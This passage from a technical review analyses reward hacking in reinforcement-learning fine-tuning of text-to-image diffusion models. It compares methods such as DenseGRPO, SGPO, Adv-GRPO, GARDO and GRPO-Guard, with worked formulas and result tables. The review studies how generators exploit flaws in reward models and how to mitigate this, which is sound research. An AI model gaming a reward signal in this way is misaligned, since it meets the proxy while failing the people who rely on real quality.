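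Deng and colleagues describe this as slight reward hacking on some tasks. Their appendix shows images that follow the prompt better but look worse. They suggest that a more precise signal makes it easier to overfit the reward model, and propose using a larger reward model.

Both methods ran for the same number of training steps, and DenseGRPO moved slightly further from the original model. Flow-GRPO might lose just as much quality if it trained long enough to reach DenseGRPO's reward, so the comparison doesn't show that DenseGRPO loses more quality for each point of reward.

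### Errors in the completed pictures

The deterministic completion only estimates how the random sampler would finish the picture. At the noise level that Flow-GRPO uses, Deng and colleagues found a late step at which every image they plotted lost reward. If the estimate were accurate, gains and losses would roughly balance. A likely reason, given by Savani and colleagues, is that the random sampler leaves visible noise in its images. The deterministic completion does not, so its pictures score too well.

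Deng and colleagues respond by setting the amount of noise separately for each step. Before training, they generate many images and count how many gain reward and how many lose it at each step. If the two numbers are nearly equal, they raise the noise at that step by 0.01, and otherwise they lower it by the same amount. This improved the final PickScore, but DenseGRPO also beat Flow-GRPO without this adjustment.

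Completing each picture accurately takes more computation. Running 20 training steps took 19 GPU hours when the method used all the remaining denoising steps, compared with 11 when it completed each picture in a single jump. However, the single jump gave worse results than Flow-GRPO.

Tong and colleagues argue that gains also miss delayed effects, since an early step changes the starting point for all later ones. They look for *turning points*, which are steps where the reward changes direction and starts to follow the image's overall trend. In the four-step example, the third step is a turning point because it reverses a loss in an image that improves overall. They give each turning point a reward that also covers later changes.

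In principle, a completed picture already reflects the later effects of each step. If the completions were accurate, the extra reward for turning points would count some of those effects twice, so it should help mainly when the completions are poor.

### Faster and steadier training

Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, by Savani and colleagues, is a similar method but normalises the gains differently. DenseGRPO divides the gains at each step by their own standard deviation, so every step has a similar influence. Savani and colleagues found that gains are largest in the early steps. Dividing the small late gains by their own small standard deviation enlarges both the gains and their errors, much as GRPO enlarges the gaps in a nearly tied group. They therefore use one mean and one standard deviation for all the gains in a group. Training was faster this way, although both versions eventually reached similar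 rewards.

The method learned faster than Flow-GRPO in all four of Savani and colleagues' main experiments and finished with a clearly higher reward in three. Each training iteration takes longer, for example 24 seconds instead of 14 with PickScore, but they report that the method still reached the same rewards in 20% to 40% less time.

Flow-GRPO also diverged in two of the additional experiments. With a reward of 80% text accuracy and 20% PickScore, it diverged after about 500 steps, while the stepwise method kept improving. With UnifiedReward, Flow-GRPO diverged consistently, while the stepwise method trained smoothly. The more detailed reward was more stable here, unlike with FinPercep-RM. Assigning credit more accurately reduces the noise in each update, whereas a defect map can add noise.

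The Flow-GRPO runs may have been unusually fragile. Liu and colleagues, who developed Flow-GRPO, trained the same generator on text accuracy alone and reached an accuracy of 0.92. Savani and colleagues also ran their main experiments without classifier-free guidance, so the generator started out making poor images.

Their evidence on reward hacking is thin. They tested the PickScore-trained models on GenEval. With guidance, the stepwise method scored 0.71 and Flow-GRPO scored 0.68, and without it both scored 0.60. GenEval is a weak measure of artifacts and style, and beyond it they only inspected sample images.

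### Does repeating one reward cause hacking?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, argued early on that ignoring the order of denoising steps leads to over-optimisation. Their method, TDPO-R, trains a small critic to predict the final score from each noisy image. A step's reward is the actual final score minus this prediction, so it is positive when the image scores higher than predicted. The method also updates the generator after every denoising step.

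TDPO-R's other component, which is unrelated to the order of denoising steps, periodically resets the critic's active neurons. Zhang and colleagues theorised that these neurons had overfitted to early training data. Resetting them reduced over-optimisation, while resetting the inactive neurons made it worse.

The TDPO-R experiments tested for reward hacking by training on one reward and tracking another. For example, when Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on aesthetic score, TDPO-R gave a higher ImageReward score than DDPO at the same aesthetic score. Comparing methods at equal reward is fairer than comparing them after the same number of steps, when a method might look safe only because it learns slowly.

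The August 2026 study *Explore or Converge?* goes further and blames hacking mainly on repeating one reward across all the steps. According to the paper, this encourages the generator to find shortcuts that raise the accumulated reward. Its method, SGPO (Stage-Guided Per-step Optimization), divides generation into three stages, using the signal-to-noise ratio and changes in how well the predicted picture matches the prompt. Each stage has its own reward:

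- Early steps earn more for moving further away from the starting noise.
- Middle steps earn the preference reward, plus a bonus for changing the predicted picture in ways that improve its match with the prompt.
- Late steps lose reward as the predicted picture moves away from the original generator's output for the same prompt.

In the main comparison, each method was trained until its aesthetic score was close to 6, then evaluated on 12 other qualities. SGPO came first or second on all 12, and the table shows three of them. FID measures how far a set of images is from a reference set, so lower is better. Higher LPIPS here means more variety. B2Diff is an earlier method for sparse rewards.

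| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Aesthetic score (the reward) | ImageReward | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.51 | 0.916 | – | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 0.897 | 95.2 | 0.601 |
| TDPO | 6.07 | 0.676 | 101.4 | 0.517 |
| B2Diff | 6.03 | 0.965 | 53.3 | 0.647 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 0.998 | 49.4 | 0.653 |

People also tended to prefer SGPO's images to those from FLUX and SDXL, whether or not those models had been trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. But SGPO did not eliminate the problem, as other measures began to decline slightly once the aesthetic score passed about 7.

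These results are good evidence that SGPO reduces hacking, but not that repeating the final reward at every step causes hacking. Doing so is the standard way to raise the average final reward, and it does not count the reward for an image more than once. SGPO also changes much more than the repetition. Its late-stage reward pulls images back towards those of the original generator, which would limit the damage from almost any reward. The paper gives no FID for the original generator, probably because that generator's images were the reference set. If so, FID favours methods that stay close to them.

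The ablation experiments don't separate these explanations. Removing the late-stage reward lowered the match with the prompt from 0.244 to 0.241 and slightly lowered variety. But no run kept the repeated reward and added only the pull towards the original generator. If such a run resisted hacking as well as SGPO does, repetition would not be the main cause.

The comparison also contradicts the earlier result for TDPO. Zhang and colleagues found that TDPO preserved ImageReward scores better than DDPO did when training on aesthetic score, but *Explore or Converge?* reports that TDPO had the lowest ImageReward score of the methods tested. The two studies used slightly different versions of Stable Diffusion, and their training settings may also have differed. If such changes can reverse the result, a learned critic does not reliably protect against hacking.

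### Mixing coarse and fine comparisons

*ConsistentRFT* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single final score and changes which images GRPO compares. Images in a group that all start from the same noise usually share a layout and differ only in details. The generator then learns mostly about details, and may add excessive sharpness, irrelevant objects or grid patterns. Images that start from different noise also differ in layout and content.

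DanceGRPO uses shared noise to avoid reward hacking and instability, but Tan and colleagues found that shared and different noise each have a drawback. They therefore alternate between 30 training iterations with shared noise (*fine* groups) and 10 with different noise (*coarse* groups).

They also add a *consistency term* to the training objective. At each step, it encourages the generator's one-jump prediction of the finished picture to match what its previous version predicted from the next, slightly cleaner image. It is meant to stop the generator from copying the irregular paths of the random sampler.

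The table shows FLUX.1-dev after training with HPS-v2.1 as the reward.

| Groups used in training | HPS-v2.1 (the reward) | CLIP (match with the prompt) | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.312 | 0.388 | 1.09 | 5.84 |
| Fine only | 0.353 | 0.361 | 1.16 | 5.90 |
| Coarse only | 0.326 | 0.375 | 1.14 | 5.93 |
| Alternating | 0.349 | 0.376 | 1.19 | 6.14 |
| Alternating, with consistency term | 0.348 | 0.384 | 1.30 | 6.20 |

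Coarse groups alone kept images closer to the prompt than fine groups did, but they also raised the reward much less, so the generator may have had less opportunity to hack the reward. The alternating run is more convincing evidence because it raised the reward nearly as much as fine groups did and matched the prompt as well as coarse groups did.

A vision-language model also rated the images for excessive sharpness, irrelevant details and grid patterns, with higher scores meaning worse artifacts. The average rose from 0.66 before training to 2.04 with DanceGRPO. Adding a KL penalty to DanceGRPO lowered it to 1.65, and using Pref-GRPO's comparisons lowered it to 1.84. Tan and colleagues' full method lowered it to 1.26, which is still almost twice the original generator's score.

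## Do comparisons with real images make a reward harder to exploit?

Rewarding separate denoising steps does not change the reward model, so the model still becomes less reliable as the generated images drift away from its training images. Liu, He and Li note that hacking often occurs where the reward model is uncertain.

One way to make a reward harder to exploit is to keep retraining the reward model on the generator's latest images, with reference images as examples of good ones. FinPercep-RM also changes its reward model during training, but on a fixed schedule. Another way is to score how closely a whole set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. DDRL also uses real data, but in a penalty on the update rather than in the reward.

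Retraining the reward model is not enough by itself to prevent reward hacking. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a generator and a reward model that adapt only to each other can settle on shared shortcuts. Real reference images provide a standard that is independent of both models.

### How Adv-GRPO retrains the reward model

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, noticed that existing reward models give many good reference images low scores. Their method, Adv-GRPO, uses such mistakes to correct the reward model during training. With PickScore as the reward and Stable Diffusion 3 as the generator, one round works like this:

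1. The generator makes 16 images for a prompt, and the current version of PickScore scores them.
2. GRPO turns the scores into advantages and updates the generator.
3. The method compares the average score of the generated images with that of the reference images.
4. If the generated images score higher, the method treats this as a sign of hacking and updates the last two layers of PickScore's image network. Otherwise PickScore stays as it is.

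The update in step 4 trains PickScore as a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell two groups of images apart. It minimises

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log R(x_{\text{ref}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 - R(x_{\text{gen}}))\big],$$

where $R$ is a score between 0 and 1. If a reference image scores 0.6 and a generated one 0.7, the loss is about 1.71. Moving the scores to 0.7 and 0.5 lowers it to about 1.05. Whatever the generator did to overtake the references now earns less.

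This rule assumes the references are better than the generated images. If the generator surpassed them, the update would lower the scores of the better images, so the quality of the references limits what training can reward.

For text rendering, Mao and colleagues use a program that checks text as the reward, and it has no weights to retrain. They therefore add a fixed second reward, the CLIP similarity between the generated image and a reference image. Because neither reward is updated, their text-rendering results are evidence for using reference images but not for updating the reward.

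### What DINO's patch features add

PickScore kept some of its biases even with these updates, so Mao and colleagues also built a reward on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. DINOv2 produces one set of features for the whole image and another for each small patch. Its weights stay fixed, and a small added network $h$ learns to score the features. The reward is

$$R = 0.7\,h(f_{\text{image}}) + 0.3\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in S} h(f_j),$$

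where $S$ is a random selection of $n$ patches. Training pushes $h$ above 1 for reference images and below −1 for generated ones.

Suppose the whole image scores 0.4 and four patches score 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and −1.7. The last patch scores low because it contains a smeared hand. The patches average 0.1, and the reward is 0.31. If the hand were normal and its patch also scored 0.7, the reward would be 0.49. A local flaw can therefore lower the reward even when the features of the whole image don't capture it.

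The effect shrinks as the number of patches grows. With 100 patches, the same hand would lower the reward by only about 0.007, and the random selection might leave it out. The training labels are also crude, because even flawless patches of a generated image count as bad examples. FinPercep-RM, by contrast, learns from defects whose locations are known.

The reward formula adds everything up into one number, so with GRPO the location of the flaw is lost, even though Mao and colleagues describe the patch features as dense signals that replace a single score. They did not test the reward without its patch term. They did try SigLIP, a vision network that they used only for whole-image features, and report that it also improved the images, but their only evidence is samples.

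### Benchmark scores and human comparisons

Adv-GRPO and Flow-GRPO reached almost the same rewards. Adv-GRPO raised PickScore from 21.70 to 22.78, Flow-GRPO raised it to 22.82, and both raised text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91. Differences in how people rated the images are therefore unlikely to come from one method having trained further on its reward.

Twelve experts compared the images on 100 prompts for each pair of methods. The table shows the win rates that Mao and colleagues highlight:

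| Adv-GRPO's reward | Compared with | Adv-GRPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore, updated | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 70.0% for quality |
| Text accuracy and CLIP similarity | Flow-GRPO on text accuracy | 85.3% for aesthetics |
| DINO, updated | Stable Diffusion 3 before training | 72.4% for aesthetics |
| DINO, updated | Flow-GRPO on fixed DINO similarity | 66.3% for quality, 75.2% for aesthetics |
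| DINO, updated | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 93.5% for quality |

The first row is good evidence that updating PickScore reduced hacking, but some hacking remained. Adv-GRPO trained on PickScore still lost some image quality compared with the original Stable Diffusion 3. The Flow-GRPO runs were also easy to beat because they apparently had no KL penalty, since Mao and colleagues list a run with the penalty separately.

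The comparison with fixed DINO similarity comes closest to isolating the benefit of updating the reward, since both methods use DINO features and reference images. But updating is not the only difference, because fixed similarity rewards closeness to a particular reference, while the discriminator rewards a general resemblance to the references. A cleaner test would train the discriminator once, freeze it, and then use it as the reward for training a generator.

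It is also unclear how many judgements each win rate is based on. The main text reports 12,000 judgements over ten comparisons, which would mean that all twelve experts judged every pair of images. But according to the supplement, three experts judged each pair, which gives 300 judgements per comparison. Even with 300 judgements, a 70% win rate would be well above chance.

### The references come from another generator

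Mao and colleagues used generated images as references in these experiments, not photographs. They made eight per prompt with Qwen-Image, a more capable text-to-image model. *AdvDMD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up discussed below, lists GenEval scores of 0.87 for Qwen-Image and 0.62 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

The discriminator therefore learns whatever separates Qwen-Image's pictures from those of Stable Diffusion 3, including style. Flaws that both generators share do not help it tell their pictures apart, so training does not push it to penalise them. This would apply to six-fingered hands if both generators often drew them.

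Some of the improvement may come from the model picking up Qwen-Image's abilities. Training on the DINO reward raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.69 and GenEval from 0.61 to 0.69, although the reward does not check text or object counts. However, ordinary training on example images reached a text accuracy of 0.68 but a PickScore of only 21.60, and people preferred the DINO-trained model more than 70% of the time for both quality and aesthetics.

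Mao and colleagues also transferred style deliberately, using anime pictures as references to teach Stable Diffusion 3 to draw in an anime style. In a separate test, 200 reference images raised DINO similarity from 0.592 to 0.621, as much as the full set did. A small collection is evidently enough to steer the generator, so a developer who wants to reduce defects without changing the style has to choose the references carefully.

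References can also serve as a baseline instead of a goal, as they do in the style detector by Ban and colleagues.

### Is adversarial training stable?

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models, also trained a generator against a discriminator. Their training was notorious for oscillating or collapsing until the generator produced only a few kinds of image.

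With GRPO, a discriminator that becomes too good may give every generated image nearly the same low score. Normalizing scores within each group then turns tiny differences into large advantages, a problem called illusory advantage. The generator can also exploit a discriminator that learns too slowly, as it would a fixed reward.

Adv-GRPO limits how fast the reward model can change. It updates PickScore only when the generated images outscore the references, keeps most of PickScore's weights fixed, and uses a learning rate that is a sixtieth of the generator's. The DINO version trains only the small added network, but updates it ten times for each generator update, which favours the discriminator.

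Mao and colleagues barely measure whether this works. Their reward curves rise steadily and level off within about 1,000 steps, but they don't report repeated runs or how well the discriminator separates generated images from references. They also state that the generated images outscored the references throughout training. If those scores came from the updated reward model, updating it never made it score the references higher. If they came from the original model, the curves show little about how the changing reward behaved.

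A fuller check could include the measures tracked in *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of generated text: the spread of the rewards, the size of the gradients and the discriminator's accuracy at each stage. The discriminator's accuracy repeatedly fell after the generator was updated. According to the paper, this is a sign that the generator had not collapsed, since repetitive output would have been easier to recognise.

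#### Unreliable rewards early in training

AdvDMD gives direct but informal evidence of instability. It combines GRPO with *distillation*, which trains a fast generator to match a slower one, so that the fast generator needs only two or four denoising steps. Its discriminator can score noisy, unfinished images, so every step gets its own reward.

In AdvDMD, Wang and colleagues found that the discriminator's rewards were unstable and poorly calibrated early in training, when neither network had learned much. They therefore relied mainly on distillation at first and delayed the full GRPO updates. They do not report how large the fluctuations were or what happens without the delay.

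With four steps, AdvDMD scored 84.65 on DPG-Bench, a test of how well images follow prompts. The original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 84.55 with 40 steps, and DMD2, an earlier distillation method with a discriminator but no GRPO, scored 82.38 with four. However, Wang and colleagues report the same 84.65 for a run that added HPS and CLIPScore to the reward. With the discriminator alone, the score was 84.06, above DMD2 but below the original generator.

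They also trained four-step generators with Flow-GRPO on fixed rewards. Training on HPS raised the HPS score from 0.282 to 0.324 but lowered DeQA from 4.14 to 3.91. They call this reward hacking, but the starting scores came from the 40-step generator, so some of the loss in quality may come from using fewer steps.

### Scoring a set of images instead of each one

A discriminator still scores images one at a time, so it cannot directly detect when a generator keeps making the same picture. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that can detect this repetition by scoring a set of images on its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from real photographs.

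FID passes both sets through a vision network called Inception and compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of their features:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated. With only one feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A generator that always makes an image with the value 5 matches the mean, and each of its images is typical, but the set has no spread, so it gets a poor FID of 4.

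Researchers usually compute FID on 50,000 images, which is too slow to repeat for every update and yields only one number. Li and colleagues make it usable with a *subset-replace* strategy:

1. The generator makes a pool of 5,000 images, spread evenly over the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
2. The method replaces 50 random images in the pool with new ones of the same classes.
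3. It computes the FID between the altered pool and 5,000 real photographs. The negative of this value is the reward for all 50 new images.
4. It repeats this with other groups of 50, normalises the rewards over the whole batch, and trains on the best quarter.
5. Every ten training steps, the current generator makes a new pool.

If one replacement gives the pool an FID of 13.98 and another gives 14.02, training favours the first. Calculating FID takes only about 8% of each step's time.

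All 50 images share one reward, so an image with a malformed animal gets the same credit as the other 49. This makes the signal even coarser for local defects than an overall score for each image, but its strength is protecting variety.

#### Training on the evaluation metric

Li and colleagues applied the method to SiT, which generates images from a class label such as "zebra". For comparison, they trained SiT on ImageReward until the score stopped rising. The images lost variety and developed rainbow patterns, and the FID rose to 34.26. Training on FID gave these results:

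| SiT-XL/2 on ImageNet | Before | After 450 steps |
|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 8.30 | 5.77 |
| Same distance with DINOv2 features (lower is better) | 230.39 | 164.88 |
| Precision (generated images that resemble real ones) | 0.698 | 0.729 |
| Recall (real images within the generator's range) | 0.753 | 0.726 |
| Coverage (real images with a generated one nearby) | 0.870 | 0.895 |

FID was the reward here rather than the independent check it normally is, so its fall from 8.30 to 5.77 cannot rule out hacking. The distance computed with DINOv2 features is better evidence because it uses a different network. The evidence on variety is mixed, since coverage rose but recall fell. No human ratings supplement these figures.

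The improvement in FID also depends on the sampler used to generate the images. It was large with the random sampler used in training but almost zero with the deterministic sampler that people normally use. SiT may therefore have partly learned to cope with the random sampler's noise. Another table in the paper lists the starting FID as 8.86 instead of 8.30, though the improvement is large either way.

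Li and colleagues describe the training as stable and monotonic, but FID did not fall steadily. It fell to 6.56 after 50 steps, rose to 7.12 after 100, reached its best value at step 450 and rose to 6.04 at step 500. They chose the checkpoint from step 450, which had the best score on the metric that served as the reward.

#### Learning only eight numbers

To avoid the random sampler, Li and colleagues also used the reward to combine saved versions of another generator, EDM2. They averaged the weights of eight checkpoints from its original training, with a small network proposing how much each checkpoint should count. The merged generator makes images with the ordinary deterministic sampler, and reinforcement learning adjusts the eight proportions. With so few numbers to change, training has little room to find new ways to exploit the reward.

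The reported gains are small. FID fell from 3.74 to 3.52 for EDM2-XS and from 2.57 to 2.52 for the larger EDM2-S. *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced these generators, had already reported 3.53 and 2.56. Compared with those figures, the improvements are only 0.01 and 0.04.

Both experiments used class labels. Text prompts have no fixed list of classes from which to build a balanced pool, and Li and colleagues leave that problem open. FID would also need a separate check that each image matches its prompt, because a varied, realistic set of images can score well even if the images are paired with the wrong prompts.

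## How much can limits on the policy update do when the reward stays the same?

Training only eight numbers left the EDM2 generator little room to exploit its reward. Most methods change far more of the generator, so they need another way to keep it from exploiting errors in the reward. The KL penalty and clipping both limit how far training can move the policy, but leave each image's score unchanged. The penalty measures that movement from a *reference model*, usually the original generator.

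### What a KL penalty does to a wrong score

With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, training maximises

$$J(p) = \sum_x p(x)\,r(x) - \beta \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the policy generates image $x$, and $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the same probability under the reference model. At the best $p$, the derivative must be the same constant $\kappa$ for every image, because the probabilities have to add up to 1:

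$$r(x) - \beta\left(\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} + 1\right) = \kappa.$$

Solving for $p$ gives the optimum, where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right).$$

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to compare two images. Suppose the reference model generates both equally often, and the reward model wrongly scores the worse one 0.1 higher. At the optimum, the worse image is $e^{0.1/\beta}$ times as likely as the better one, which is 7.4 times at a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.05 and 1.6 times at 0.2. With only these two images, the generator would produce the worse one 88% of the time under the weaker penalty and 62% under the stronger one, so even the stronger penalty leaves the rate above the 50% before training.

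The stronger penalty weakens the effect of correct scores as much as that of incorrect ones. If the better image had the extra 0.1, its share would fall from 88% to 62%.

The penalty most restricts learning of good images that the reference model rarely makes. Suppose a correct image starts out 1,000 times less likely than a faulty one. To become equally likely, its reward must be higher by $\beta \ln 1000$, where $\beta$ is the penalty strength. This gap is about 0.35 at $\beta = 0.05$ and 1.38 at $\beta = 0.2$. The larger gap is impossible if rewards run from 0 to 1.

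A counting experiment by He and colleagues fits this pattern. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts for one to nine objects, then tested it on prompts for ten, which the original model got right 1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 28% without a penalty, 27% with a penalty of 0.01 and 9% with a penalty of 0.04.

GRPO also makes the penalty uneven. It divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$ but not the penalty, so the penalty's effective weight relative to the raw reward is roughly $\beta\sigma_r$. In a group with a standard deviation of 0.1, a penalty weight of 0.04 acts like a weight of 0.004 with undivided rewards. The penalty is weakest in nearly tied groups, where GRPO already enlarges small scoring errors.

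### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO stands for Gated and Adaptive Regularization with Diversity-aware Optimization. He and colleagues argue that only images with undeserved rewards need a penalty, so the method looks for images that score much better on the training reward than on two other reward models, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward:

$$U(x) = w(r) - \frac{w(r_{\text{aesthetic}}) + w(r_{\text{ImageReward}})}{2}.$$

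Each $w$ is the share of other images in the batch that image $x$ beats on that score. Suppose an image beats 90% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward. Its $U$ is 0.65, which is suspiciously high. If it instead beat 85% on aesthetics and 75% on ImageReward, $U$ would be only 0.10. GARDO applies the KL penalty to the roughly 10% of images with the highest $U$. It never adds the aesthetics and ImageReward scores to the reward.

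This depends on the extra models detecting what the reward misses, and Hong and colleagues found both models unreliable on structural artifacts. A badly bent sign with legible text could therefore go unpenalized.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy when the two drift too far apart, or after a fixed number of steps. It does this because an outdated reference holds back improvement. But each replacement also carries any errors the policy has already learned into the new reference. In the two-image example, a full round of training at a penalty strength of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the worse image by about 1.65. Four such rounds, each starting from a new reference, multiply them by about 7.4, the same as one round at 0.05. GARDO doesn't train each round to its optimum, so this is only a rough guide, but a given penalty protects less as the replacements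 accumulate.

The third part of GARDO rewards variety. It converts each image into DINOv3 features, measures the distance to the nearest neighbour in the group, and multiplies the image's advantage by this distance if the advantage is positive. If two images both have an advantage of 1 but distances of 0.3 and 0.1, their advantages become 0.3 and 0.1, so the more unusual image is reinforced more strongly. Negative advantages stay the same so that the generator isn't rewarded for images that are unusual but bad.

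He and colleagues tested the method on text rendering, again with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. "No division" means they removed the standard deviation from the advantage formula. Diversity is the average distance between images made from the same prompt.

| Training | Steps | Text accuracy (the reward) | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
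| GRPO, no penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| GRPO, no penalty, no division | 600 | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| GRPO, KL penalty of 0.01, no division | 600 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 600 | 0.91 | 22.41 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 22.31 | 9.51 | 21.03 |

After 600 steps, GARDO had nearly the same text accuracy as training without a penalty and kept almost all of the original quality and variety. Removing the division alone helped a little, which suggests that enlarged advantages caused only part of the damage. The diversity term improved more than diversity, raising HPSv3 from 9.22 to 9.75.

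The ordinary KL penalty preserved PickScore and HPSv3 slightly better than GARDO did, but text accuracy reached only 0.86. GARDO's main advantage may be speed, since in *Flow-GRPO* training with an ordinary penalty eventually caught up with training without one. *GARDO* does not include a longer run with the ordinary penalty, so we can't compare the two methods at the same text accuracy.

After longer training with GARDO (1,400 steps), text accuracy was 0.96, but the quality scores PickScore and HPSv3 had both fallen below their starting values. The drop is far smaller than without a penalty, which suggests that GARDO slows reward hacking more than it prevents it.

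GARDO did better than either alternative at producing images that the original model rarely made. It drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, ten percentage points more than GRPO without a penalty.

### Real data in place of a reference model

A KL penalty also preserves the reference model's flaws, because it penalizes moving away from them as much as any other change. DDRL avoids this by anchoring the policy to real data.

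The ordinary penalty takes images from the policy and measures how much more likely they are under the policy than under the reference model. DDRL reverses the direction. It takes real examples and penalises the policy for making them unlikely:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta) = \text{constant} - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

The ordinary training loss on real images can stand in for $\log p_\theta(x)$, which nobody can compute exactly. The generator therefore learns from the reward and from real images at the same time.

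This penalty protects variety well because it grows quickly if the generator stops making some kinds of image found in the data. It is less sensitive to new kinds of bad image. Suppose 90% of a generator's images match the data perfectly and the other 10% are hacks that never occur in the data. The penalty is only $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.11, however bad the hacks are. The ordinary penalty would be much larger if the reference model almost never made such images.

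Xu and colleagues also combined a reward with training on real photographs, but they worked on image restoration, where every input comes with the correct picture. A text-to-image prompt has many good answers, so the choice of data matters more. Poor or narrow data would pass its faults on to the generator, much as Adv-GRPO's references pass on their style.

### Updating fewer denoising steps

Training can also be limited to some of the denoising steps. In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) argue that changing every step at once gives the generator too many ways to raise its reward by producing less varied images. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 20 denoising steps, to raise CLIPScore. Training changed only 5 steps at first, then 10, 15 and finally all 20, with 10 iterations at each stage.

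They also measured how strongly the whole denoising process squeezes different starting noises into similar images, using the logarithm of the change in volume. A more negative number means more squeezing. The value was −27,568 when training changed all the steps and −25,963 when training changed only some, a difference of 3.7 standard errors. The clearest evidence that the restriction itself helps is that DDPO also kept more variety at a similar reward when it changed any five steps instead of all 20.

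The full method does more than restrict updates. While generating training images, it follows four candidates per prompt, and every five steps it drops unpromising ones and copies promising ones. On prompts about animals doing human activities, the results were:

| Method | CLIPScore (the reward) | LPIPS between images for one prompt (higher means more variety) | Success on rare prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
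| DanceGRPO | 0.389 | 0.762 | 62% |
| iADD | 0.383 | 0.769 | 78% |
| iADD with GRPO | 0.413 | 0.778 | 88% |

"Rare prompts" are those for which the original model seldom produced a high-scoring image, and success means reaching a CLIPScore of 0.34. Encouragingly, the method in the last row improves on DanceGRPO in all three columns, so limiting updates need not lower the reward. However, part of the gain must come from the search for promising candidates, and success on rare prompts is also measured with the training reward.

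In a blind study with 30 prompts, 40 raters chose iADD's images as the best more often than those from DDPO or B²-DiffuRL, an earlier method that updates only the late steps. iADD still lost some variety on the wider set of image prompts. Its Inception Score, which rises with variety and recognisable content, fell from 1.351 to 1.324.

### Why clipping fails to restrain good scores

*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that clipping in flow models rarely keeps one batch from reinforcing a high-scoring image too strongly, though it is meant to.

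The reason lies in $\rho_t$, the ratio between a step's probabilities under the updated and old policies. For Gaussian steps, its logarithm is

$$\log\rho_t = -\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta t} - \frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}}.$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the means predicted by the old and new policies, $\epsilon$ is the noise the sampler drew, and $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$ is the standard deviation of the noise it added. The first term is always negative, so it pushes the ratio below 1 after any change to the policy, while the sign of the second term is random.

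If the first term is −0.0027 and the second is 0.0005, the ratio is about 0.9978. Flow-GRPO uses a clip range of 0.0001, so clipping starts above 1.0001 for a good image and below 0.9999 for a bad one. At this ratio, training continues to reinforce the good image but stops discouraging the bad one. An image with an undeserved high reward is likewise reinforced without clipping.

The size of both terms also depends on the noise level, which differs between steps. The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* shows that Flow-GRPO's clipping happened almost entirely at the last of eight steps, and always at the lower limit.

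GRPO-Guard removes the negative shift and the dependence on noise:

$$\log\hat\rho_t = \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\left(\log\rho_t + \frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta t}\right) = -\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon.$$

In the example, adding back 0.0027 leaves 0.0005 before the rescaling, so the ratio is now above 1 and clipping can restrain it. GRPO-Guard also gives the steps more equal weight. The gradients at some steps were about 20 times as large as at others in Flow-GRPO, and about 2.5 times as large in GRPO-Guard.

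Wang and colleagues tested the method without any KL penalty. Image quality in the table is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so the original generator scores 1. The standard method is Flow-GRPO for Stable Diffusion and DanceGRPO for FLUX.

| Generator and reward | Training reward, standard → GRPO-Guard | Image quality, standard → GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.84 → 0.89 |
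| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text accuracy | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.1 → 23.3 | 1.16 → 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.88 → 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text accuracy | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.96 → 1.02 |

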